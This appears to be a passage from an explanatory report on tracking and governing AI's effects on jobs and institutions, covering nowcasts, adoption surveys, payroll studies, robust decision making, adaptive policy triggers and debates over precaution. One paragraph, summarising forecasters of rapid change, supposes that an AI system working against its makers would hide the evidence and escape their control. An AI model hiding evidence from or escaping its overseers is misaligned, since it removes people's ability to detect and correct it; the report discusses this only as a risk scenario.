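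In October the Bank was considering a test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). In November it announced that its 2027 operational resilience test would include threats from advanced AI (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026). That test examines how firms would respond to cyberattacks and disrupted services. A bank that kept its payments running throughout such an attack could still lose heavily if AI trading systems all sold the same assets, which is the danger the committee had in mind.

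### Risks without a pass mark

Stress tests of banks and pension programmes can have pass marks because people agree on what failure means and can measure how close it is. People can do neither for several structural risks. Kilian lists the erosion of people's agency, trust and social cohesion among the possible harms, but no institution has defined a minimum level for any of them. Gradual disempowerment has no agreed measure, no minimum level and no one with the authority to set one.

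Some parts of these risks can be tested against a fixed standard. A government could require that every agency be able to do its essential work for a week without AI, or that courts be able to overturn an AI system's decision within 30 days, and run drills to check. Passing these drills would show that people can still step in, but not that they would choose to, or that they would understand an AI system's decision well enough to notice an error.

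Passing a financial test can even hide a structural problem. With strong growth, the pension programme stays solvent even though workers' share of national income has fallen by a quarter. If the government took more of its other revenue from AI companies, it could pass every budget test while coming to depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this loss of dependence.

If labour force participation is 61%, the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues imply US employment-to-population ratios of about 59%, 58% and 54% at the start of 2030. The extreme scenario is at the bottom of the range from the economists' survey, but the scenarios have no probabilities, so they are not a reason to change that range. The government could still use the extreme scenario to test whether unemployment insurance could handle 12% unemployment.

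## Tracking AI's effects as they happen

A government that has tested its unemployment insurance against a severe scenario still has to notice when one begins. Tracking is easier than prediction in that the events have already happened. But official figures arrive late, and early figures on a new technology often measure something slightly different from what people want to know.

### Estimating GDP before the official figure

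A nowcast is an estimate of the present, or the very recent past, made before official figures arrive. US statisticians publish their first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends. In the meantime, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs a model called GDPNow. It divides GDP into 13 components, estimates each from monthly data such as retail sales and housing starts, and updates the total whenever a new figure comes out.

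This works because much of a quarter's growth is settled early. Growth in the second quarter compares average output in April to June with average output in January to March. In terms of each month's growth, that is roughly

quarterly growth = ⅓ February + ⅔ March + April + ⅔ May + ⅓ June

April's growth counts in full because it raises output in all three months of the quarter, while June's raises only the last. If monthly growth rates vary equally and independently, the uncertainty shrinks like this:

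| Latest month with data | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance still unknown | 74% | 26% | 5% | 0% |

Real nowcasts always have some error, because monthly data leave out parts of the economy and statisticians revise them. In the decade or so after 2011, GDPNow's last estimate before each release differed from the first official figure for annualised GDP growth by an average of about 0.8 percentage points.

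Unusual events can cause much larger errors. In early 2025, traders shipped large amounts of gold into the United States ahead of possible tariffs. Official statisticians leave investment gold out of the imports they use to calculate GDP, but GDPNow included it. Its final estimate for the quarter was a 2.7% fall in GDP, while the first official figure was a 0.3% fall.

### What went wrong with Google Flu Trends

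In 2008 Google began using people's searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor about flu-like illness. The CDC's count took a week or two to come out. Google's estimates looked accurate at first, but they missed the 2009 swine flu, which spread outside the usual season. Google revised the model, but the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, and early in 2013 its estimate was about twice the CDC's.

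*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) explains that Google looked through 50 million search terms for those that best fitted 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms will fit by chance. Searches about high school basketball, for example, rise and fall with the flu season, and Google's engineers had to remove them by hand. Google also kept changing its search engine. When it began to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses, people probably made more flu searches without being any sicker.

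A projection from the CDC's older figures alone had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, against 0.49 for Google's model, and combining the two reduced the error to 0.23. In 2015 Yang, Santillana and Kou published a method that adds recent CDC figures to the search data and refits the model every week. The search data were useful, but they needed regular correction from a slower, more reliable source. Many of the quick measures of AI's effects still lack such a correction.

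### Counting the firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers 1.2 million businesses in rotating groups. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that each two-week round in late 2025 drew about 20,000 replies, and that 10–11% of respondents did not know whether their firm used AI.

Until October 2025, the bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". In September 2023, 3.7% said yes, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*, and the share later rose to about 10%. In November 2025 the bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17%. Anyone who joined the two series would conclude that AI use had grown by 70% within weeks. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption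 among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to uses the old question had missed, such as marketing and accounting.

The new question may still miss many firms that use AI. The main survey in European countries lists eight AI technologies and counts their use for any business purpose. In those countries, about five times as many firms use AI for some purpose as for production. If the same ratio held in the United States, the 7% of firms counted under the old question in early 2025 would correspond to 34%.

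Other surveys give very different figures because they count different things. Allen compares the Census figure for late 2025, 18% of firms, with two others: 41% of workers said they used generative AI at work, and executives' answers implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that use AI. These figures could all be true. Suppose a town has nine firms with 10 workers each and one with 210. The big firm and one small one use AI, and so do half of their workers. Then 20% of firms use AI, 73% of workers are at a firm that uses it, and 37% of workers use it themselves.

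Allen thinks such differences in what the surveys count probably explain most of the gap. However, when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weighted the Census answers by employment, the share rose only from 18% to 32%, so most of the gap to 78% must have other causes. Executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in a government form, and Allen suggests they may also feel pressure to report AI use because it looks efficient.

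Changes within a single survey with constant wording are more informative for tracking than any of these levels. The Census figure stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Goldman Sachs's tracker had reached 25.0% of establishments by December, according to market commentary reposted in Freedom Bunker's *ADP Private Payrolls Miss As October Gets Revised Down* (2026).

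### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known measure of AI's effect on jobs uses data from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, since they did not leave exposed jobs at a higher rate.

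The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline, but that figure came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm. By the new measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four points in eleven months, not the six that the headlines suggest.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Other changes could also explain it. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, remote work may have made firms less willing to train beginners, and the pandemic disrupted the education of people now entering office jobs. The table below shows how the estimate changes when they adjust for these explanations. It covers firms with records since 2018 and compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The ranges are calculated from the standard errors.

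| Adjusted for | Relative change, workers aged 22–25 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost nothing, although the measure of sensitivity to them predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could miss an effect on office work. Education explains much more, but the reason is unclear. If AI is best at what people learn from textbooks, it will hit graduate jobs hardest, and adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. If something other than AI hurt young graduates, the smaller, adjusted figure is more accurate.

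The timing is also ambiguous. The economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he suspects remote work is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had risen sharply during the pandemic relative to the least exposed. That advantage had disappeared by late 2022. Employment in the exposed occupations then kept falling further behind for more than three years, which a return to normal after the pandemic would not explain.

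Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the main figures every month, using data from 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022. It had the June 2026 figures by 22 July. ADP Research reported that young people's employment in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower in June than a year earlier. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that the July fall was 3%, the 34th fall in a row. The long run of falls is informative, but the difference between June and July could easily be noise.

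### Why other data show less

Many studies based on household surveys have found little effect. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no relation between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found no widespread job losses either. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the dashboard's sample in 2022, and somewhat more than half of them had exposed jobs. An 11% fall in employment among those with exposed jobs lowers total employment by less than half a percent.

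Household surveys are also too small to follow such groups closely. If each round of a survey includes n people from a group, the random error in the measured change is about √(2/n). With 100 young software developers, the error is 14%, which is more than the fall the survey would have to detect, and it only drops to 2% with 5,000.

The payroll data cover millions of people, but ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and the sample has too many people in exposed occupations and leaves out new businesses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the payroll data with the American Community Survey, a large household survey whose latest available data were from 2024. From 2022 to 2024, the changes for the most and least exposed fifths differed by 13 points in the payroll data but by only 2 in the survey, too small a difference to distinguish from zero.

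The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differed for education, health and public administration, where the survey showed young people's employment doing much better in exposed jobs than in other jobs, and ADP showed it doing slightly worse. New population weights in the survey account for some of this difference. Young people who would once have joined ADP's clients may also have found similar work elsewhere, in which case part of the loss in the payroll data reflects a shift to other employers.

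Evidence from other countries is mixed too. A Statistics Canada study, reported in Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, compared monthly hiring rates for workers aged 15 to 29 in the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026. Rates fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily replace, the reverse of the American pattern. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern as in the United States, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI use, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). The Danish finding weakens the case that AI is the main cause, though firms could have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve.

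Vacancies can show AI's effects earlier than employment does, since a firm may stop advertising a post long before its staff shrinks. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes an index from the credit insurer Coface and a French research group. In the third quarter of 2026, vacancies in France had grown 12.4% less since 2022 for every additional 10 percentage points of exposure to AI, with similar results in Germany and Sweden. Vacancies for experienced people did about as badly as those for beginners, whereas the American payroll data show a gap only for the young. Vacancies are an imperfect measure, though, because AI makes it easy to write advertisements for jobs that a firm doesn't seriously mean to fill.

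### Which jobs count as exposed

Most of these studies depend on one of several rankings of occupations by exposure. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five of them, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *We are driving in the fog*. Two use records of what people do with the chatbots Claude and Copilot. The other three rely on experts' judgement, ChatGPT's rating of its own usefulness for each task, and mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. The measures of what AI could do give higher scores than the records of use. They disagree most about jobs that often appear on lists of threatened occupations, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

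Errors in a ranking of jobs by AI exposure usually make an effect look smaller. Suppose employment truly falls by 11% in exposed jobs and grows by 10% in an equally large group of other jobs, but the ranking puts a quarter of each group in the other. The measured changes are then −5.75% and +4.75%, and the gap shrinks from 21 points to 10.5. A study that finds no effect may therefore have used a poor ranking. The choice of ranking mattered less in the payroll data, where young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10–13% under each of five alternative rankings. Disagreement between rankings matters more when a government is choosing particular occupations to help.

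Usage data from AI companies can also show whether people hand tasks over to AI or work on them together with it. The Anthropic Economic Index classifies conversations with Claude in this way, and by the work task they resemble. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had fallen most in occupations where users mainly handed tasks over. This is their best evidence that AI contributed to the fall, because interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

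But the index covers the customers of one company, Claude itself classifies the conversations, and the company decides what to publish. The first release in 2025 covered only the consumer app, while later ones also include use through other firms' software, so differences between releases may come from the change in coverage. A conversation about tax law doesn't show whether the user is an accountant, or whether anybody lost work because of it. Outside researchers could correct for some of this if several companies published the same figures in the same categories.

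### What economists are asking for

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published "We Must Act Now". They warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study this transformation and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's productivity gains is among the lowest, also signed, so people can agree on the need for better evidence without expecting a boom.

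The statement is too short to specify which data researchers need, but some researchers have done so elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would be frequent records of everyone's employment, with age and occupation. In the United States, employers already report wages to state unemployment insurance offices, but in most states these reports omit the worker's occupation. Adding it would make the records far more useful at a modest cost to employers. The St. Louis Fed's researchers want American and European surveys to move towards asking the same questions, and Allen wants figures on how much AI output customers buy and at what price. At a Hamilton Project event, the economist Jed Kolko called the early research inconclusive and a weak signal about the future, and urged researchers to contribute to shared data.

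### What is tracked outside employment

Stanford's researchers also follow 12 indicators of whether AI is transforming the US economy as a whole. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two is capital's share of income, which was rising long before ChatGPT and so would probably look much the same without AI. Growth in total factor productivity, which AI ought to raise, showed no break from recent years.

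Far less information exists on decisions handed over to AI. One exception comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires larger online platforms to report to a public database each decision to remove or restrict content, and whether software made it. US federal agencies publish lists of the AI systems they use, but each system appears once, whether it handles ten cases a year or ten million. Neither source shows how often a person overrules the software, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. A tax office or a bank could measure this by logging what the system recommended, what the employee decided, and how long each decision took. If employees agree with 99.9% of recommendations after four seconds each, their approval is probably a formality.

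### When tracking can replace prediction

If people can still correct a harm after they have seen it, nobody needs to predict it. That requires

time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect < time until the harm is hard to undo

The economist Anton Korinek, one of the organisers of "We Must Act Now", worries that the left side is too long for AI. "Waiting for certainty means arriving too late," he said in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). How much a delay costs depends on how fast the harm grows. Something that doubles every four months doubles three times in a year, so it grows eightfold during a one-year delay:

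| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | In 12 months | In 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 36 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

With a one-year delay and the fastest growth, a government has to act when the harm is only an eighth of the level at which it becomes hard to undo. At that point the harm may be too small to show up in a survey.

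METR's time horizon has recently doubled about that fast, but the social effects measured so far have grown much more slowly. Under the old Census question, the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, a doubling time of about 16 months. When effects grow this slowly, the total delay can be longer.

The delay has been long, however. According to the Stanford dashboard, once researchers adjust for the broadest set of other causes, the decline in jobs exposed to AI becomes statistically significant only in 2024. The first study appeared eight to 20 months later, in August 2025, and in late 2026 economists still disagree about the cause. If legislators then needed a year to pass a subsidy for junior posts and firms needed another to respond, a graduate who was 22 in 2024 would be at least 26 before the subsidy helped her. Studies of earlier recessions found that people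 who graduate into a bad labour market earn less for up to ten years. Tracking would therefore come too late for her, but perhaps in time for students now in secondary school.

A government can decide faster by choosing in advance which measurements will trigger which actions. That doesn't help with gradual disempowerment, because there is no agreed way to measure it, so it could go undetected indefinitely. Decisions could also take longer as the harm grows, because the voters and officials who would have to act are the people losing influence. For a risk like this, judging the odds in advance is better than waiting for data.

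### Indicators that become targets

Even a good indicator can stop working once people have a reason to influence it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. For example, if a government taxed layoffs caused by AI, firms could attribute them to something else or not replace people who leave. Young workers' employment has already fallen mostly through reduced hiring, so a count of AI layoffs could fall while the labour market got worse.

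Executives who report AI use to please investors can inflate adoption figures. Measures of AI's effects can also become misleading without anyone intending it. If schools hand out a list of exposed occupations and students avoid them, young people's employment in those occupations will fall because fewer of them apply, and the fall will look like an effect of AI. Vacancies and starting pay could help show whether employers want fewer beginners or fewer beginners are applying. Both should fall if employers want fewer beginners, but if fewer beginners apply, vacancies should stay open longer and pay should rise.

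It is safer to track data that are hard to fake, such as payroll and tax records, and to keep some measures that carry no reward or penalty. Officials should also regularly compare each quick indicator with a slower one from a different source. If a firm's reported AI use rises every quarter while its spending on AI and its output per worker stay flat, the firm is probably treating reported use as a target.

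Data up to late 2026 show no broad loss of US jobs, and the shortfall among young workers is too small to move the national employment ratio much. These data give forecasters no reason to change the range for 2030 from the economists' survey. If the shortfall spreads to workers in their thirties, who are far more numerous, forecasters should lower the whole range. Monthly payroll data could show that spread within months, but not whether AI caused it.

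## Choosing measures that do not rest on one forecast

A government has to set its training budget before anyone knows how far job losses from AI will spread. If the people involved can't agree on the odds of each future, they may still be able to agree on a policy that does tolerably well in most futures, or on one they can change in time. The standard advice, which is to estimate the odds and choose the policy with the best average result, doesn't help much in that case.

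### Running a policy through many futures

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, RAND, 2003) calls this situation deep uncertainty. Analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model is right, what the probabilities are or how to value the possible outcomes. AI's effect on work fits every part of this definition. Economists disagree about how fast wages adjust, forecasters about how fast AI will improve, and voters about how much extra output would make up for lost jobs.

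Their method, robust decision making, starts from a policy instead of a forecast. An analyst simulates the policy in a large number of plausible futures and uses a computer to find those where it does badly. She then changes the policy to fix the weakness and searches again. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes this as stress-testing strategies. The analyst can't find a weakness that appears only in a future nobody included, so Lempert, Popper and Bankes would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that matters.

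They tried the method on global sustainable development. After rejecting several candidates, they arrived at a policy that sets environmental targets ten years ahead and adjusts its measures every year to reach them, within a cost limit. It did well in a wide range of futures under four sets of values. RAND experts stood in for the real parties in this demonstration, so it doesn't show that governments would have agreed.

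To compare policies, they use regret, an idea they take from the statistician Leonard Savage:

regret = result of the best available policy for that future − result of the chosen policy

Suppose a state is choosing between three training policies. All the numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the net benefit in millions of dollars, with the regret in brackets. The last column uses probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% for the three futures.

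| Policy | Few people lose jobs | A steady flow do | Many do at once | Worst regret | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing courses | 100 (0) | 60 (20) | −200 (400) | 400 | 79 |
| Build a large programme now | 0 (100) | 70 (10) | 200 (0) | 100 | 20.5 |
| Start small, ready to expand | 70 (30) | 80 (0) | 120 (80) | 80 | 74 |

Keeping the existing courses has the highest expected benefit, but starting small has the smallest worst-case regret. The first result depends on putting the chance of mass job losses at 5%. If we keep the steady flow at 15% and raise the chance of mass job losses to anywhere between about 6% and 41%, starting small also has the highest expected benefit. Two people who put that chance at 10% and 40% should therefore choose the same policy, and they don't need to agree on the number first.

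Choosing by worst regret alone can give strange results, as Savage knew. Suppose an official proposes guaranteeing every office worker a place, with benefits of −50, 0 and 250. The guarantee's worst regret is 150, so it doesn't win. But it raises the best result for mass job losses from 200 to 250, which raises the worst regret of starting small to 130. The large programme, with a worst regret of 100, now wins, although neither it nor starting small has changed. The rule also gives a one-in-a-million future as much weight as a likely one.

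Lempert, Popper and Bankes therefore don't apply it mechanically. They look for policies with small regret in most futures, then tell decision-makers in which futures those policies would do badly. They concede that robustness doesn't suit everyone. An entrepreneur who will risk failure for a chance of great wealth, for example, cares most about the few futures with enormous gains.

### Deciding the next step in advance

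Starting with a small measure works only if the state expands it in time. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two methods for planning such changes. Planners take the steps needed now and choose signposts, the facts they will monitor. For each signpost, they set a trigger, a value at which they will take a step they have already prepared.

The planners also estimate when each measure will stop meeting its target, which Haasnoot and colleagues call its sell-by date. A rough date is enough, such as "in about 50 years, at earliest 40 and at latest 60". They draw the possible sequences of measures like the lines of an underground map. In the paper's example, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. One replacement lasts about five more years, another fails in only one scenario, and two others last the full century. The map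 shows that if the planners chose the first replacement because it was cheap, they would soon have to pay for another.

A trigger has to come early enough for the next measure to be ready when it is needed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state's courses have 5,000 places a year and adding more takes 18 months. If the number of people who need a place doubles every three years, the state has to start adding places when that number reaches about 3,500. If it doubles every year, the state has to start at about 1,800. An adaptive plan still needs an estimate of how fast things can change, but not a forecast of where they will end up. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favours targeted, adaptive measures over sweeping ones because AI's effects on workers will be uneven.

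### The Thames plan

London has one of the longest-running plans of this kind. The Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river, has protected the city from tidal floods since the early 1980s. In 2012 the Environment Agency published a plan to 2100 that kept open several options for replacing the barrier. The agency checks the plan's indicators every five years. The deadlines below come from its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

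| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide what will replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The barrier was closing more often, which suggested raising the upstream defences before 2065. According to Brand and Haigh, closures have to average no more than 50 a year to leave enough time for maintenance. Sea level, the most obvious signpost, would not have justified moving the upstream deadline. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) found that the sea had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than planned, but *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the ten-year review found the rise in line with the plan.

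In August 2026 the Financial Times reported, according to 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*, that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Unnamed officials said that frequent closures had made it wear out faster and interfered with repairs, and that closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. The 2023 update allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation, so if London needs the new barrier between 2050 and 2060, it should choose one between 2020 and 2030. The agency may be able to build faster, but it may have discovered the problem through its monitoring after the best time to decide.

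The plan has still done better than a fixed one would have, in that the agency could move deadlines without starting again. It is hard to say how much better. Haasnoot and colleagues quote a warning that following a single plan can't prove a planning method unless there is a competing plan to compare it with, and London has no such comparison. Planners also have decades to respond to rising seas, but they may have less time to respond to AI.

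### Three positions on AI

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that regulators should act before they have complete evidence. It compares AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread and may be useless once everyone is sure of the danger. According to the paper, where failures can spread between connected systems, the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of acting early often grows linearly. A regulator might therefore tighten a safety standard after interim tests reveal a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final results.

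They add that measures have to work at the scale of the technology. People can't check every decision of a trading tool that thousands of firms use, so automated oversight may be necessary despite its risks. Finally, they want rules that change as regulators learn more. The case for early action is strongest for AI systems with many connections to other systems, and much weaker for those in closed settings.

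Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for a different approach in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and spreading those products through society. Spreading is slow because firms have to reorganise their work, as they did with electricity, and it is slowest where mistakes can kill people. Society therefore has time to notice harms and correct them.

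Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that probabilities of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is no record of similar events and no theory to derive them from. They don't think such numbers can justify restrictive measures such as limiting who may build powerful models, which could itself do harm by concentrating power in a few companies and making society depend on them. They prefer measures that build resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Examples include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against cyberattacks.

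People who forecast rapid change, such as the AI Futures Project, reply that the most dangerous development may not have to spread through society. An AI company can use a new system in its own research as soon as it is ready, without customers, retrained staff or new laws. If better AI then speeds up the research that improves AI, the company could go within months from useful assistants to systems it can't control. A system working against its makers would also have a reason to hide the evidence. A trigger based on visible harm might then never be reached, or be reached too late for anyone to respond.

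### The facts they disagree about

Much of this dispute is about the inputs to one comparison. Acting early is worthwhile if

p × (loss if we act late − loss if we act early) > extra cost of acting early

where p is the probability of the danger. Suppose a measure costs $2 billion. If the harm spreads slowly and people can undo most of it, acting early might save only $5 billion, and p has to exceed 40%. If the harm is fast and permanent, acting early might save $200 billion, and 1% is enough. These numbers are invented, but they show that people with the same view of p can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about speed, reversibility or cost.

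The adoption figures so far support Narayanan and Kapoor on speed. The share of American firms using AI barely changed in the first months of 2026. But this is weak evidence about what happens inside AI companies, where the other side expects the rapid change. Better evidence would be regular, independently checked figures on how much of those companies' research AI does and how much it speeds that research up.

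Some harms are easier to reverse than others. A state can reopen a training course it closed too soon, but nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Gradual disempowerment is somewhere in between. A legislature could formally take back decisions it had left to AI, but voters might no longer be able to force it to.

The downsides of acting early vary just as much. Incident reporting costs little, while a halt to training large models could delay new medicines. Kolt and colleagues' contrast between multiplicative and linear costs doesn't always hold, because lost growth also compounds. If a restriction lowered yearly growth from 2% to 1.9%, output after 20 years would be about 2% lower than without the restriction. A licensing system could also be hard to repeal once licensed companies lobbied to keep it.

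### Objections to precaution and to waiting

The precautionary principle supports action before anyone has proved a risk, and often requires anyone proposing a risky activity to show first that it is safe. Critics object that it ignores what society gives up by restricting a technology. Cass Sunstein has long argued that, taken strictly, the principle forbids everything, since restrictions have risks too. Kolt and colleagues reply that regulators can reserve it for risks that would spread quickly through connected systems. This helps regulators choose between risks, but they still have to judge which ones would spread.

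Very large losses create another difficulty. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing it is worth $10 billion, so policy ends up depending on a probability that nobody can defend or refute. Refusing to use such numbers doesn't remove the problem, because a government that does nothing is acting as if the chance were close to zero.

David Collingridge made the standard objection to waiting in 1980, that a technology is easiest to control while its effects are unknown and hard to change once they are known. His remedy, according to Haasnoot and colleagues, was to monitor the effects closely and prefer decisions that people can correct later. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this remedy, since they want governments to collect evidence and build defences in the meantime, but it doesn't satisfy someone who expects an irreversible change within months.

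Comparing regret can settle part of the dispute. Incident reporting, independent tests of AI models and drills for working without AI have little downside if progress is slow and help if it is fast, so both sides have reason to support them. But none of these measures would be enough to stop the events in *AI 2027*. With a measure that might, such as a mandatory pause, governments would have large regret in one future if they adopt it and in another if they don't, so the two sides still have to argue about how likely those futures are.

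### Triggers in actual AI rules

Kolt and colleagues looked at four prominent frameworks for governing AI, from the United States, China and the European Union. All four had mechanisms for revision, but none of these mechanisms specified what information would lead to a revision. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, because a detailed rule can't anticipate every contingency and an open-ended one lets regulators respond to surprises. But discretion also makes it easier to put off a decision, and Lempert, Popper and Bankes warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to delay hard choices.

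The EU's AI Act has a numerical trigger for extra duties. Once training a general-purpose model has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and its developer normally has to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶. These triggers can apply before anyone is harmed, which suits the case for early action. But they measure the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation.

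These thresholds also go out of date. The computation used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, new models would pass a threshold set at ten times the computation of the largest existing model in about 18 months. A trigger also stops working if the rule that contains it is revoked. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was one of the four frameworks, and his successor revoked it in January 2025.

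No agreed indicator could trigger measures against gradual disempowerment, so they would have to apply from the start. One example is a right to have an automated decision reviewed by a person who has the power to overrule it.

In the employment example, a federal programme already extends unemployment benefits when a state's insured unemployment rate passes a fixed level. The programme works without a forecast for December 2030. That rate leaves out graduates who never found a first job, so Congress could add a trigger based on young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI.
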